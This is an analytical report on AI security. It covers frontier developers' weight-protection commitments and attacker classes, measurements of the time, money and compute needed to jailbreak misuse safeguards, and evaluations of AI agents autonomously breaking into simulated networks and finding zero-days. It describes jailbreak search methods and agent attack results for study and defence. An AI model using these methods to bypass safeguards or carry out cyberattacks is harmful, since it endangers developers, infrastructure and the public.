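Anthropic has tied its security commitments to types of attacker for several years. Under the 2025 version of its policy, a model with certain dangerous capabilities had to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, one of Anthropic's own levels. Anthropic would check whether the model was "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". This wording defines the attackers by their lack of ties to a state and doesn't mention their tools.

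The planned ASL-3 measures included requiring several people to approve access to weights, and using fake weights to lure intruders into revealing themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard's scope, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insider threats in general, so a developer could meet the narrowed standard and still fall short of SL3.

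In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the new policy requires protection against insiders, recommends that the industry guard against everyone up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* attributes the split to Anthropic's argument that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. Mowshowitz objects that if the industry needs a measure to be safe, a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough.

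By contrast, the security section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, names no RAND level and no class of attacker, with or without AI tools. It lists general standards such as ISO 27001 and measures such as encryption, approval by several people, rate limits on access, and staff screening. OpenAI says that continuous monitoring and improvement keep these controls in step with "changing risks and operational needs".

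The omission is striking because the same document details how AI could help attackers. In the second of its three tiers for cyber offence, a model "provides substantial capability uplift to small organizations by removing existing bottlenecks". In the third, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. OpenAI uses these tiers to judge the risk its models pose to others, but doesn't explain how its own security would change if thieves had a model in one of the upper tiers.

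OpenAI also has an older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches a "Critical" capability threshold. A commentary on the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, asked the company to state which threats and actors it planned to withstand, and to keep open the option of reaching SL5. The policy may have changed since, because in August 2026 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting it after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

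Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's scale more directly in 2025, recommending RAND security levels for models that reach particular capability thresholds.

### Why automation matters to classes based on people and weeks

The definitions of OC1 to OC5 do not mention AI tools. If one person directs a large number of AI agents for several days and achieves as much as ten professionals would in several months, the operation fits OC1 by the number of people and the time spent, but it belongs in OC3 by what it can do.

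The phrase "comparable to" favours judging attackers by capability. On that reading, RAND doesn't need to change its definitions, but the attackers in each class would change. Some hobbyists would move up to OC3, and a developer worried only about hobbyists would need SL3 instead of SL1. The lists of typical attackers would be out of date, but RAND already treats them only as examples.

This reading leaves open which AI tools, if any, the ten professionals in the definition have. If they always have the latest tools, OC3 becomes more dangerous every year and SL3 becomes harder to reach, although its wording stays the same. If they have only the tools of 2024, the class stays fixed and more people qualify for it as tools improve. RAND's definitions don't specify a year. OpenAI avoids this problem in one of its tiers for biological and chemical weapons by comparing a model's help with the tools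 available in 2021. OC5 partly avoids it too, because its definition measures expertise against public knowledge, which advances as tools improve.

The gaps between the classes are uneven, so automation wouldn't affect them all equally. As a rough illustration, "several days" could mean 5 working days, "several weeks" 20, "several months" 60 and "years" 720 (three years of 240 working days).

| Class | Working days for the whole team | Increase over the class below |
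|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 5 | – |
| OC2 | 20 | 4 times |
| OC3 | 600 | 30 times |
| OC4 | 24,000 | 40 times |
| OC5 | 720,000 | 30 times |

On these assumptions, a tool that made an OC1 attacker four times as productive would give it as much labour as OC2. Matching OC3's labour would take a 120-fold increase. The later section on AI agents reports the speed-ups researchers have measured. But labour is only part of each definition. An agent can write software around the clock, but it can't give its user legal cover, a bribed employee or decades of access to telephone networks. Automation can therefore replace more of what defines the lower classes than the upper ones, where more of the advantage comes from being a state.

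Automation also weakens the link between headcount and budget. An OC3 group has up to $1 million and ten people. If it can spend most of that money on AI agents, its headcount no longer limits how much work it can do, and its budget becomes the better guide to its strength.

If attacks become cheaper, attackers may also launch more of them, but RAND's feasibility scores apply to a single operation. RAND points out that the chance of at least one success is higher if many attempts are likely. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, for example, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. A developer could therefore face a much greater risk even if no attacker had moved into a higher class.

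RAND's publications support revising the scores more clearly than revising the attacker classes. The 2024 report describes its scores as estimates of current feasibility that might change substantially, and predicts that new infrastructure will make existing attacks more accessible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also call their framework a starting point, but they did not change the attacker definitions. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote both reports, is more explicit about AI in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, which warns of "less-resourced adversaries that will be increasingly empowered by AI models themselves". This is a reason to expect attackers in the lower classes to become more capable, although Nevo uses it to argue for a national effort to reach SL5.

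The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, takes a similar view of threat models in general. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends updating them regularly, partly to "consider changes to the attacker-defender balance in light of dual-use capability increases". That balance also depends on defenders, who can use the same tools. Gekker and colleagues want developers to use AI to write more secure code and audit systems at scale. If that works, the measures needed for SL3 might not have to grow as fast as attackers' abilities.

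Timing is the harder problem for the upper levels. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that China's AI ecosystem is about seven to eight months behind the US frontier and says US adversaries will eventually have models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. Attackers' tools could therefore change considerably within a year, while the buildings, chips and vetted staff that SL5 requires take several years to prepare.

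## Measuring the effort it takes to defeat misuse safeguards

Someone who wants to use a frontier model's dangerous capabilities can open an account and try to get past the misuse safeguards instead of stealing the model's weights. Researchers have estimated the effort this takes in hours of expert work, dollars and computing operations. None of the estimates comes from a certification scheme, and they disagree more than is apparent from their headline numbers.

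### What a success rate leaves out

Public tests of safeguards often report only the success rate of attacks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, its November 2026 results were 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 attempts on the first model and 50 on the second. Fifty attempts could take a script a few seconds, or weeks if the developer closes the attacker's account after every third one. The index launched in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores how reliably models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, but it doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes either.

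*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with two imaginary models. One writes a defamatory article on the first attempt, and the other only on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts scores both as 100% unsafe. Attempts can also differ in how much computation they use. On one real model, all three automated attacks tested eventually succeeded on every request, but the most demanding needed 6.4 times as much computation as the least demanding to reach a 50% success rate.

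A low success rate may also mean only that the testers used weak attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), who adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attack success rates originally reported for those defences were near zero.

### Expert time

The best-known figures for expert time are in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2025. Experts at the institute, a government body, pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. They compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to defeat the second's, about 40 times as long.

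The expert spent 10 minutes on the first system finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public, and 7 hours on the second developing a new jailbreak. In certification terms, the first task was mostly exploitation and the second mostly identification. The second system was still much better defended, presumably because nothing public worked on it. But if somebody published the new jailbreak, later attackers might need only minutes to break the second system, until the developer fixed the vulnerability.

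The expert time needed to defeat safeguards also varies widely within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute reported about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers' investment seems to explain such differences better than the models' abilities do. Across the models in a public competition, scores on a standard ability test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

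The 40-fold difference comes from two systems and one type of misuse. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts, but gives no figure. It also warns that a compliant answer may not indicate risk, because the comparison doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

Newer results are for cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These results show that experts could still defeat a leading developer's safeguards within a working day in 2026. They don't extend the trend from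 10 minutes to 7 hours, because that trend is for biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended categories, and cyber safeguards are a separate set of defences.

### Money

In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking AI models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 techniques, most of them from public sources, into 1,500 candidate attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer, a person who tests systems by attacking them, chose the other 500. The researchers tested the candidates on four flagship models.

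The full test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried each candidate jailbreak on eight requests per domain and ran larger tests only on those that succeeded on at least half. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain.

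| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen candidates | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Skill made a large difference on the two weaker models. The share of candidates that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini, although the expert hadn't tailored the attacks to either model. The true shares are probably higher, because the automated scoring missed about 24% of the answers that human reviewers counted as successful attacks, while wrongly flagging only about 2% of the failures as successes.

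The averages of $58 and $278 are simply the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would expect to pay for the first one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

In this calculation, the attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests, drops those that succeed on fewer than half, and tests the rest on about 100. The researchers also adjust for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one idea reveal only one weakness. Finding a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain, except in biology, where random search found none for either model. An attacker who skips the quick first test pays 5 to 11 times as much for the same jailbreak. Certifiers would use the lower figure, since a rating depends on the least effort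 that succeeds.

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. The researchers are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak by this method would cost at least $14,200, if one exists among attacks of this kind. The bound is the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing, so it can't show whether Claude is harder to break than GPT. The headline claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold comes from comparing this bound with the simple averages. If we use the first-success estimates instead, the bound is about 70 to 140 times the cost for Grok, so the claim roughly holds.

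FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is less careful than the full report. It says $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every domain, but the report found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. It also gives $24 as the price of defeating Grok's cyber safeguards, apparently a simple average, whereas the first-success estimate is $206.

All these prices cover only providers' fees for using their models. They leave out wages, account bans, and the cost of building the toolkit, which the attacker is assumed to have already. Random search on Grok took about 16 candidates per success, and the first test alone sent the model 40 harmful requests for each candidate, or more than 600 per success. An ordinary customer who sent that many might well lose the account before finding anything.

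Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses. These attacks cost more to run but can work against the best-defended models, and an AI agent could plausibly automate much of the search. The exclusion helps explain why FAR.AI found no universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 while the UK AI Security Institute found some within hours. Timing also helps explain the difference, because the institute tested the model before launch and OpenAI then fixed the attacks it reported. The figure of "more than $14,000" is the cost of one search method, and a skilled attacker with a better method might pay less.

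The same report sets out a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered attack built from the listed techniques can reliably obtain usable help in the five domains. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure. Failing it means that the model lacks defences other developers already use. The list of techniques has a similar role to the smartcard industry's catalogue of attacks, but the standard gives a pass or fail instead of a rating.

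### Computation

Prices in dollars change whenever a provider changes its fees. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count the arithmetic operations an attack needs, following the cryptographers' idea of a work factor, the amount of computation needed to break a system. They add up the operations of the target model, any second model that helps the attacker, and the model that judges whether each answer is harmful. Running a model once takes about

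*C* ≈ 2*NL*

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the values set in training) and *L* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it processes. Their main measure is the average computation spent per request by the time half the requests have succeeded.

In one study, researchers tested ten small open models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, against three kinds of automated attack. Bigger models weren't much safer. Within one model family, a roughly 15-fold increase in size multiplied the computation needed by 20 for the most demanding attack, but by only 2.8 for the least demanding, which an attacker would choose. Much of the 20-fold increase probably comes from the formula used to calculate computation, since every run of a larger model takes more operations even if the model is no more resistant to attack.

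Further training sometimes reduced the computation needed for an attack. For one model, the least demanding attack took 52 trillion operations after the first stage of training that followed the base model, and 26 trillion after two more stages. For another model, dedicated safety training raised this figure only from 21 to 25 trillion, and made the model easier to break for attackers who had its weights. The computation needed to attack the safety-trained model varied about fivefold between types of harm and was lowest for cybercrime.

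The ratios are more reliable than the absolute amounts, because by the paper's own formula, judging one answer would take about 32 trillion operations, which is more than several of the reported totals for a whole attack. Computation was hardly an obstacle, since a full run of 200 requests took between half an hour and ten hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly 9 seconds to 3 minutes per request.

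Computation is also a less suitable measure of attack effort for hosted models, because the developer runs the model and the attacker just pays a fee. It may better measure how hard the developer has looked for weaknesses. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on an A100, a common AI chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. To estimate the effort an attack takes from that figure, one would also need to know how many jailbreaks the search found and how quickly.

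### From effort to an estimate of risk

Whether a model that takes seven hours to jailbreak is too dangerous to release depends partly on how many would-be attackers would give up sooner. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could include this in its decision. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer and novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

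The developer first gives a red team a representative set of harmful requests and records how many each member gets answered over time. Banning testers' accounts would disrupt this work, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

The developer then puts these times into a model of risk. Without safeguards, the expected harm per year is

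*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend. Safeguards change only *p*:

*p*<sub>with safeguards</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>without safeguards</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is the number of requests the attacker gets answered, *Q* is how many they would make per day if the model refused nothing, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time spent evading the safeguards.

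Suppose an attacker needs answers to 90 requests and can use three answers a day, so the project takes 30 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 20 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success on day 50 instead of day 30. This delay prevents a lot of harm if most attackers would give up within a month, but very little if most would persist for a year. The last step is to subtract the risk that would exist without the AI model, which leaves the risk the model adds.

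Attack potential excludes likelihood, motive and harm by design. Clymer and colleagues include all three in their model, and these are the hardest inputs to estimate. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious ones. One assumption is that the AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

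In one simulation, someone releases a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless. With the example numbers used, risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, so a developer that responds within one month is in time. This argument doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

Clymer and colleagues don't model novices who use AI to find jailbreaks. Their rules could cover this case, because they require the red team to have at least the resources that novices have. If novices get an AI tool that searches for jailbreaks, the red team needs it too, or the estimate of *E*(*r*) will be too high.

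### How the measures compare with certification

| Factor in attack potential | UK AI Security Institute | Timm and colleagues | Ehghaghi and colleagues | Clymer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Hours of expert work | Not counted | Replaced by computation | Hours of red-team work |
| Expertise | Always expert | Random search compared with one expert | Automated attacks only | Testers at least as able as novices |
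| Knowledge | Not a separate factor | Mostly public techniques | Weights needed for one attack | Testers know at least as much as novices |
| Access | Not a separate factor | Fees for each request, but no bans | Up to ten attempts per request | Bans and identity checks, converted to time |
| Equipment | Not a separate factor | Toolkit assumed to be free | Computation | Resources at least equal to a novice's |

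None of the four combines the factors into one score. FAR.AI's comparison of random and expert search comes closest to measuring how much expertise helps, but it involved only one expert.

Certification scales would also miss most of these differences. The smartcard table has one boundary at an hour and the next at a day, so 10 minutes and 7 hours fall into neighbouring bands. In the general methodology, both fall into the lowest band. Certifiers chose these bands for attacks that can take months, and a scale for misuse safeguards would need narrower bands for short attacks.

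A published universal jailbreak works like the script in the smartcard rules. Clymer and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal only if it is automatic or trivial for a person to apply. Most of the hours and dollars reported above therefore measure the effort of identification. For a hosted model, the effort of exploitation depends largely on how the developer responds to the jailbreak.

Patching a published jailbreak doesn't necessarily block the idea behind it. Timm and colleagues expected providers to have blocked widely shared prompts, so they rebuilt the underlying ideas in new forms. Many of these worked on the two weaker models. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. In the safety case, the developer updates its models every day and pays people who report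 jailbreaks. It also buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

Account bans make a jailbreak take more effort the more it is used. A thief who knows how to attack one chip can repeat the attack on the next without the chipmaker noticing, but someone who repeats a jailbreak has to send more requests through the developer's monitoring and find a way to open another account after each ban. A jailbreak that rarely triggers an alarm is therefore more useful to an attacker than an equally effective one that gets noticed.

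A developer can also withdraw the model. In June 2026, the US government barred non-US citizens from using Claude Fable 5, reportedly after Amazon discovered a jailbreak that let the model search for software vulnerabilities. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic suspended everyone's access because it couldn't tell which users were citizens. It announced the model's return on 30 June, 18 days after the government's order. In the meantime, the suspension blocked all legitimate uses of the model along with the attack.

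*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that someone who wants dangerous help can try another model if the first one refuses. Certification has no equivalent of this, because someone who wants to steal a key from a bank card has to attack that card. Making one model hard to break protects the public only if other models with similar abilities are also hard to break.

### Developers' objections and the replies

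OpenAI argues that an attacker must complete a series of steps to cause severe harm, and that its safeguards obstruct the attacker throughout, so defeating one safeguard shouldn't count as causing a disaster. This is a fair criticism of measurements that stop at the model's answer, and certifiers also insist on rating the whole attack. But Penligent reports that the jailbreaks found in GPT-5.6 kept working through long tasks involving software tools, and didn't seem to reduce the model's performance. In cyberattacks, at least, one jailbreak may get an attacker through several steps.

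OpenAI also says that it reproduced and mitigated the attacks reported before the launch of GPT-5.6, but the UK AI Security Institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. After the earlier tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, and The Decoder reports that the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. A developer can reasonably call measurements made before such updates out of date, but fixing that requires testing the new version.

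Jailbroken answers may also be poor. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. They argue that recent research found jailbreaking barely reduces the ability of the most capable models, and that any loss would be too small to explain the gap between the four models they tested. The institute's evidence is more direct, because its jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of similar models without safeguards.

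Developers and testers may also disagree about which requests a model should refuse. Anthropic has listed which cyber harms Fable 5's filters are and aren't designed to block, so a tester could report a bypass for a request the filters were never meant to stop. FAR.AI tried to avoid such disputes by having outside experts review half of its 360 requests. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with legitimate ones. Timm and colleagues reply that the models refused almost all of these requests as harmful when nobody used a jailbreak.

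## How much AI agents speed up attacks on software and hardware

A jailbreak matters to certifiers only if the jailbroken model makes some other attack easier. Researchers measure this mostly with AI agents, in which a model plans its work, runs software tools and reacts to the results. In 2026, agents began to carry out whole attacks on simulated company networks without human help, for a few hundred dollars of computing. There is less evidence on attacks against chips, and more of it concerns analysing measurements than taking them.

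### Results on networks and real software

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to chain many steps and recover when one fails. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, imitates the IT network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls than an earlier one, and its designers didn't build in an attack route. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results apply to attackers who have defeated the safeguards or have a comparable model without any.

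OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy on all 12 of its runs. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run took the five hours mentioned in the title and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, succeeded on all 11 runs that finished, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompting.

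Irregular, which sells attack exercises to AI developers, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge in its FrontierCyber suite has a goal that testers can verify, but no planted weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. While working on the challenges, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days (previously unreported vulnerabilities), including one in a widely deployed database system and one in the JavaScript engine of a common browser.

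The table shows these results alongside older ones. The figures for AISI's other tests come from its reports *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Decoder reported the success rates on expert-level tasks.

| Test | Task | Difficulty for people | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow tasks, expert level | Find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system | Typically ten years' experience or more | GPT-5.5: 71.4%; Claude Mythos Preview: 68.6% | About $15 a task for the older Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks of any level that it always solved |
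| The Last Ones (AISI) | 32-step attack on a small, undefended network | About 20 hours for an expert | Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 runs; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 | About $85 a run for Claude Opus 4.6, which did not finish |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | Break into a better-protected network with no planted route | – | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 | Median $168 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Reach a security goal on real software or hardware | Four grades of predicted difficulty | GPT-6 Astra: Easy 63%, Medium 30%, Hard 39%, Elite 0% | Substantially less per success than GPT-5.6 Sol, at equal token prices |
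| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out a multi-stage operation | – | GPT-6 Astra: 59% on average | – |

Irregular didn't predict the difficulty of challenges very well. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, with Sol scoring 17% on Hard and 15% on Medium. AISI has noticed the same mismatch, with AI struggling on some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completing others that people find hard. An agent's score is therefore a poor guide to the human skill an attack would take, which the expertise factor in a rating describes.

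### Elapsed time and task horizons

AISI tracks progress with *task horizons*. A model's task horizon is the time a human expert would take on tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability, which AISI sets at 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to complete 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes and resemble those in the test suite. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.

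To measure the trend, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date:

*H* = *H*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>

where *H*<sub>0</sub> is the horizon at the start, *t* is the time since then and *d* is the doubling time. In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time at 8 months, which multiplies the horizon by almost three in a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which multiplies the horizon by almost six. Leaving out any single model moves the newer estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

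Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI can no longer measure their horizons properly with its suite, because the longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI can still calculate a horizon only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, whereas agents on its ranges may use up to 100 million.

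Chris Meserole, who directs the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee in June that these models had not broken the trend. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) cites a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87% within about a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos scored 93%. Mythos beat the forecast by only six percentage points, but that means about half as many failures, and a test with a maximum of 100% can't show a large jump near the top. AISI's finding deserves more weight here because its cyber tasks are closer to attack work.

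Certifiers score the elapsed time of an attack, which even a well-measured horizon doesn't capture. A 12-hour horizon describes work that would take a person 12 hours, but the agent might need 20 minutes or two days for it. The horizon also allows one failure in five, while elapsed time runs until the attack succeeds. AISI's tasks are self-contained exercises, whereas an evaluator counts the whole attack, including the weeks an attacker might spend looking in the wrong place. Growing horizons show that agents can take over longer parts of an attack, but not how many fewer points the attack would score for elapsed time.

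The Zero Energy times are closer to what a certifier needs because they cover a whole attack on a network, but they are machine hours. ENISA's rule of dividing unattended hours by three would turn the median of 15.4 hours into about five hours of work. The rule fits agents badly because it doesn't account for how many run at once. An attacker who runs ten agents in parallel may finish sooner without working any longer.

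None of these results comes from timing people and agents on the same attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, but it plots the agents' progress against tokens, not hours. Agent times are available for Zero Energy, but some news stories misleadingly compared the five-hour run with five months of human work. Thesis9 points out that AISI spent those five months building the range. We therefore can't tell from these results whether agents provide the 120-fold increase in labour that would let RAND's OC1 attacker match OC3.

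Costs allow a rougher comparison. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, $168 would buy less than two hours of an expert's work. The agent would be cheaper unless the expert could break into Zero Energy in that time, which seems unlikely because security specialists designed the network to resist attack.

### Expertise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its narrow tasks by the experience they typically require. Of the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 suit apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 suit experts. According to AISI's reports at the time, the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half in 2025. By the end of April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were solving around 70% of expert-level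 tasks.

Smartcard evaluators recognise an expert by the ability to devise new attacks, not by years of experience. AISI says that in Zero Energy both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research", in which they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools instead of just applying known techniques. It had not seen agents do this on its ranges before. The zero-days that Irregular reports are further evidence of this ability. In software, at least, agents now do some of the work that used to distinguish experts.

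AI agents can change an attacker's options without carrying out the whole attack. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that most defenders depend on *attacker scarcity*. Sophisticated attacks take rare skills and a lot of time, so the few people capable of them choose valuable targets. A software company with 50 employees is fairly safe from these people, even if its defences are weak, because they have more valuable targets to attack. An agent that speeds up only the slowest steps, such as finding a vulnerability or writing code to exploit it, lets the same experts attack more targets and lets less skilled people attempt harder ones. Irregular therefore thinks that early evaluations put too much weight on whether a model could complete an attack alone.

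The argument is persuasive about expertise, although Irregular sells the kind of testing it recommends. But skill may not be the only thing in short supply. Attackers also have to avoid detection and use what they steal, and speeding up one step helps less if another then holds up the attack. Scarcity also affects how many attacks take place, which attack potential doesn't measure.

Skilled people still get more out of the tools. When AISI used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human effort, including one in which a person worked alongside the model, gave more conclusive results. The exercise was time-limited and covered a single target, but it suggests that an expert with an agent is still a stronger attacker than an agent alone.

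The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' safety frameworks mostly set cyber thresholds at the point where a model gives substantial help to people with limited expertise or carries out a whole attack by itself. The frameworks generally don't discuss what the most skilled and best-funded attackers could do with the same model, although a product certified at AVA_VAN.5 should resist those attackers. Evidence about how much AI helps novices comes from controlled trials with people, which none of the agent tests can replace.

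### Equipment

Even GPT-6 Astra, which costs $429 per break-in, would count as standard equipment on price alone, but access to the model matters more than price. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cyber requests only to a small group of approved security users, and monitors their use. Controlled distribution can make equipment bespoke, so an evaluator might reasonably treat that version differently from one that anyone can buy.

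This difference may not last long. AISI compared closed models with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, and found that the open models performed like closed ones from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI doesn't predict that open models will match the more recent jumps in closed models' performance as quickly. If the four-to-seven-month gap held, an open equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027, early in the life of a five-year certificate issued today.

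Open models are also cheaper to run. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are prices per attempt, and a successful attack costs more if some attempts stall partway. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) already sees attackers combining widely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. A developer's control over distribution therefore limits who can use the best model, but doesn't make AI agents in general hard to obtain.

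### Attacks on chips

Attacks on chips combine computer work with laboratory work. In *Large Language Models in side-channel cryptanalysis*, an early study, Waligóra (2025) tested how much of the computer work a language model could handle by giving two OpenAI models control of a measuring set-up. The models were versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The target, an ordinary microcontroller rather than a certified secure chip, ran three widely used encryption libraries and a simple password check.

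Waligóra tried eight attacks, seven based on power consumption and one on timing. GPT-4 completed six in a single session, although it needed ready-made lookup tables for four. GPT-4o completed all eight, five without examples of how to use the tools. The division of work is more useful than the success rate for rating attack potential.

| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Providing the board and the measuring equipment | Waligóra |
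| Providing software to control them | Waligóra |
| Planning the steps and writing code for the target | The model |
| Taking the measurements | The equipment, on the model's command |
| Providing fast statistical software | Waligóra |
| Choosing what to look for and interpreting the results | The model |
| Finding the smallest number of measurements that would suffice | Neither model finished |

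In one published transcript, building the code, taking 200 measurements and analysing them took about 12 seconds of machine time, and the model recovered one byte of the key. The model had written the target's code, and the analysis software identified the correct answer for it. Under the smartcard rules, that target would be a sample with known secrets. The correct value ranked first among the 256 possibilities, so an attacker without the answer would have picked it too. But the experiment shows only that a model can analyse a co-operative target, which is much easier than stealing an unknown key from a protected product.

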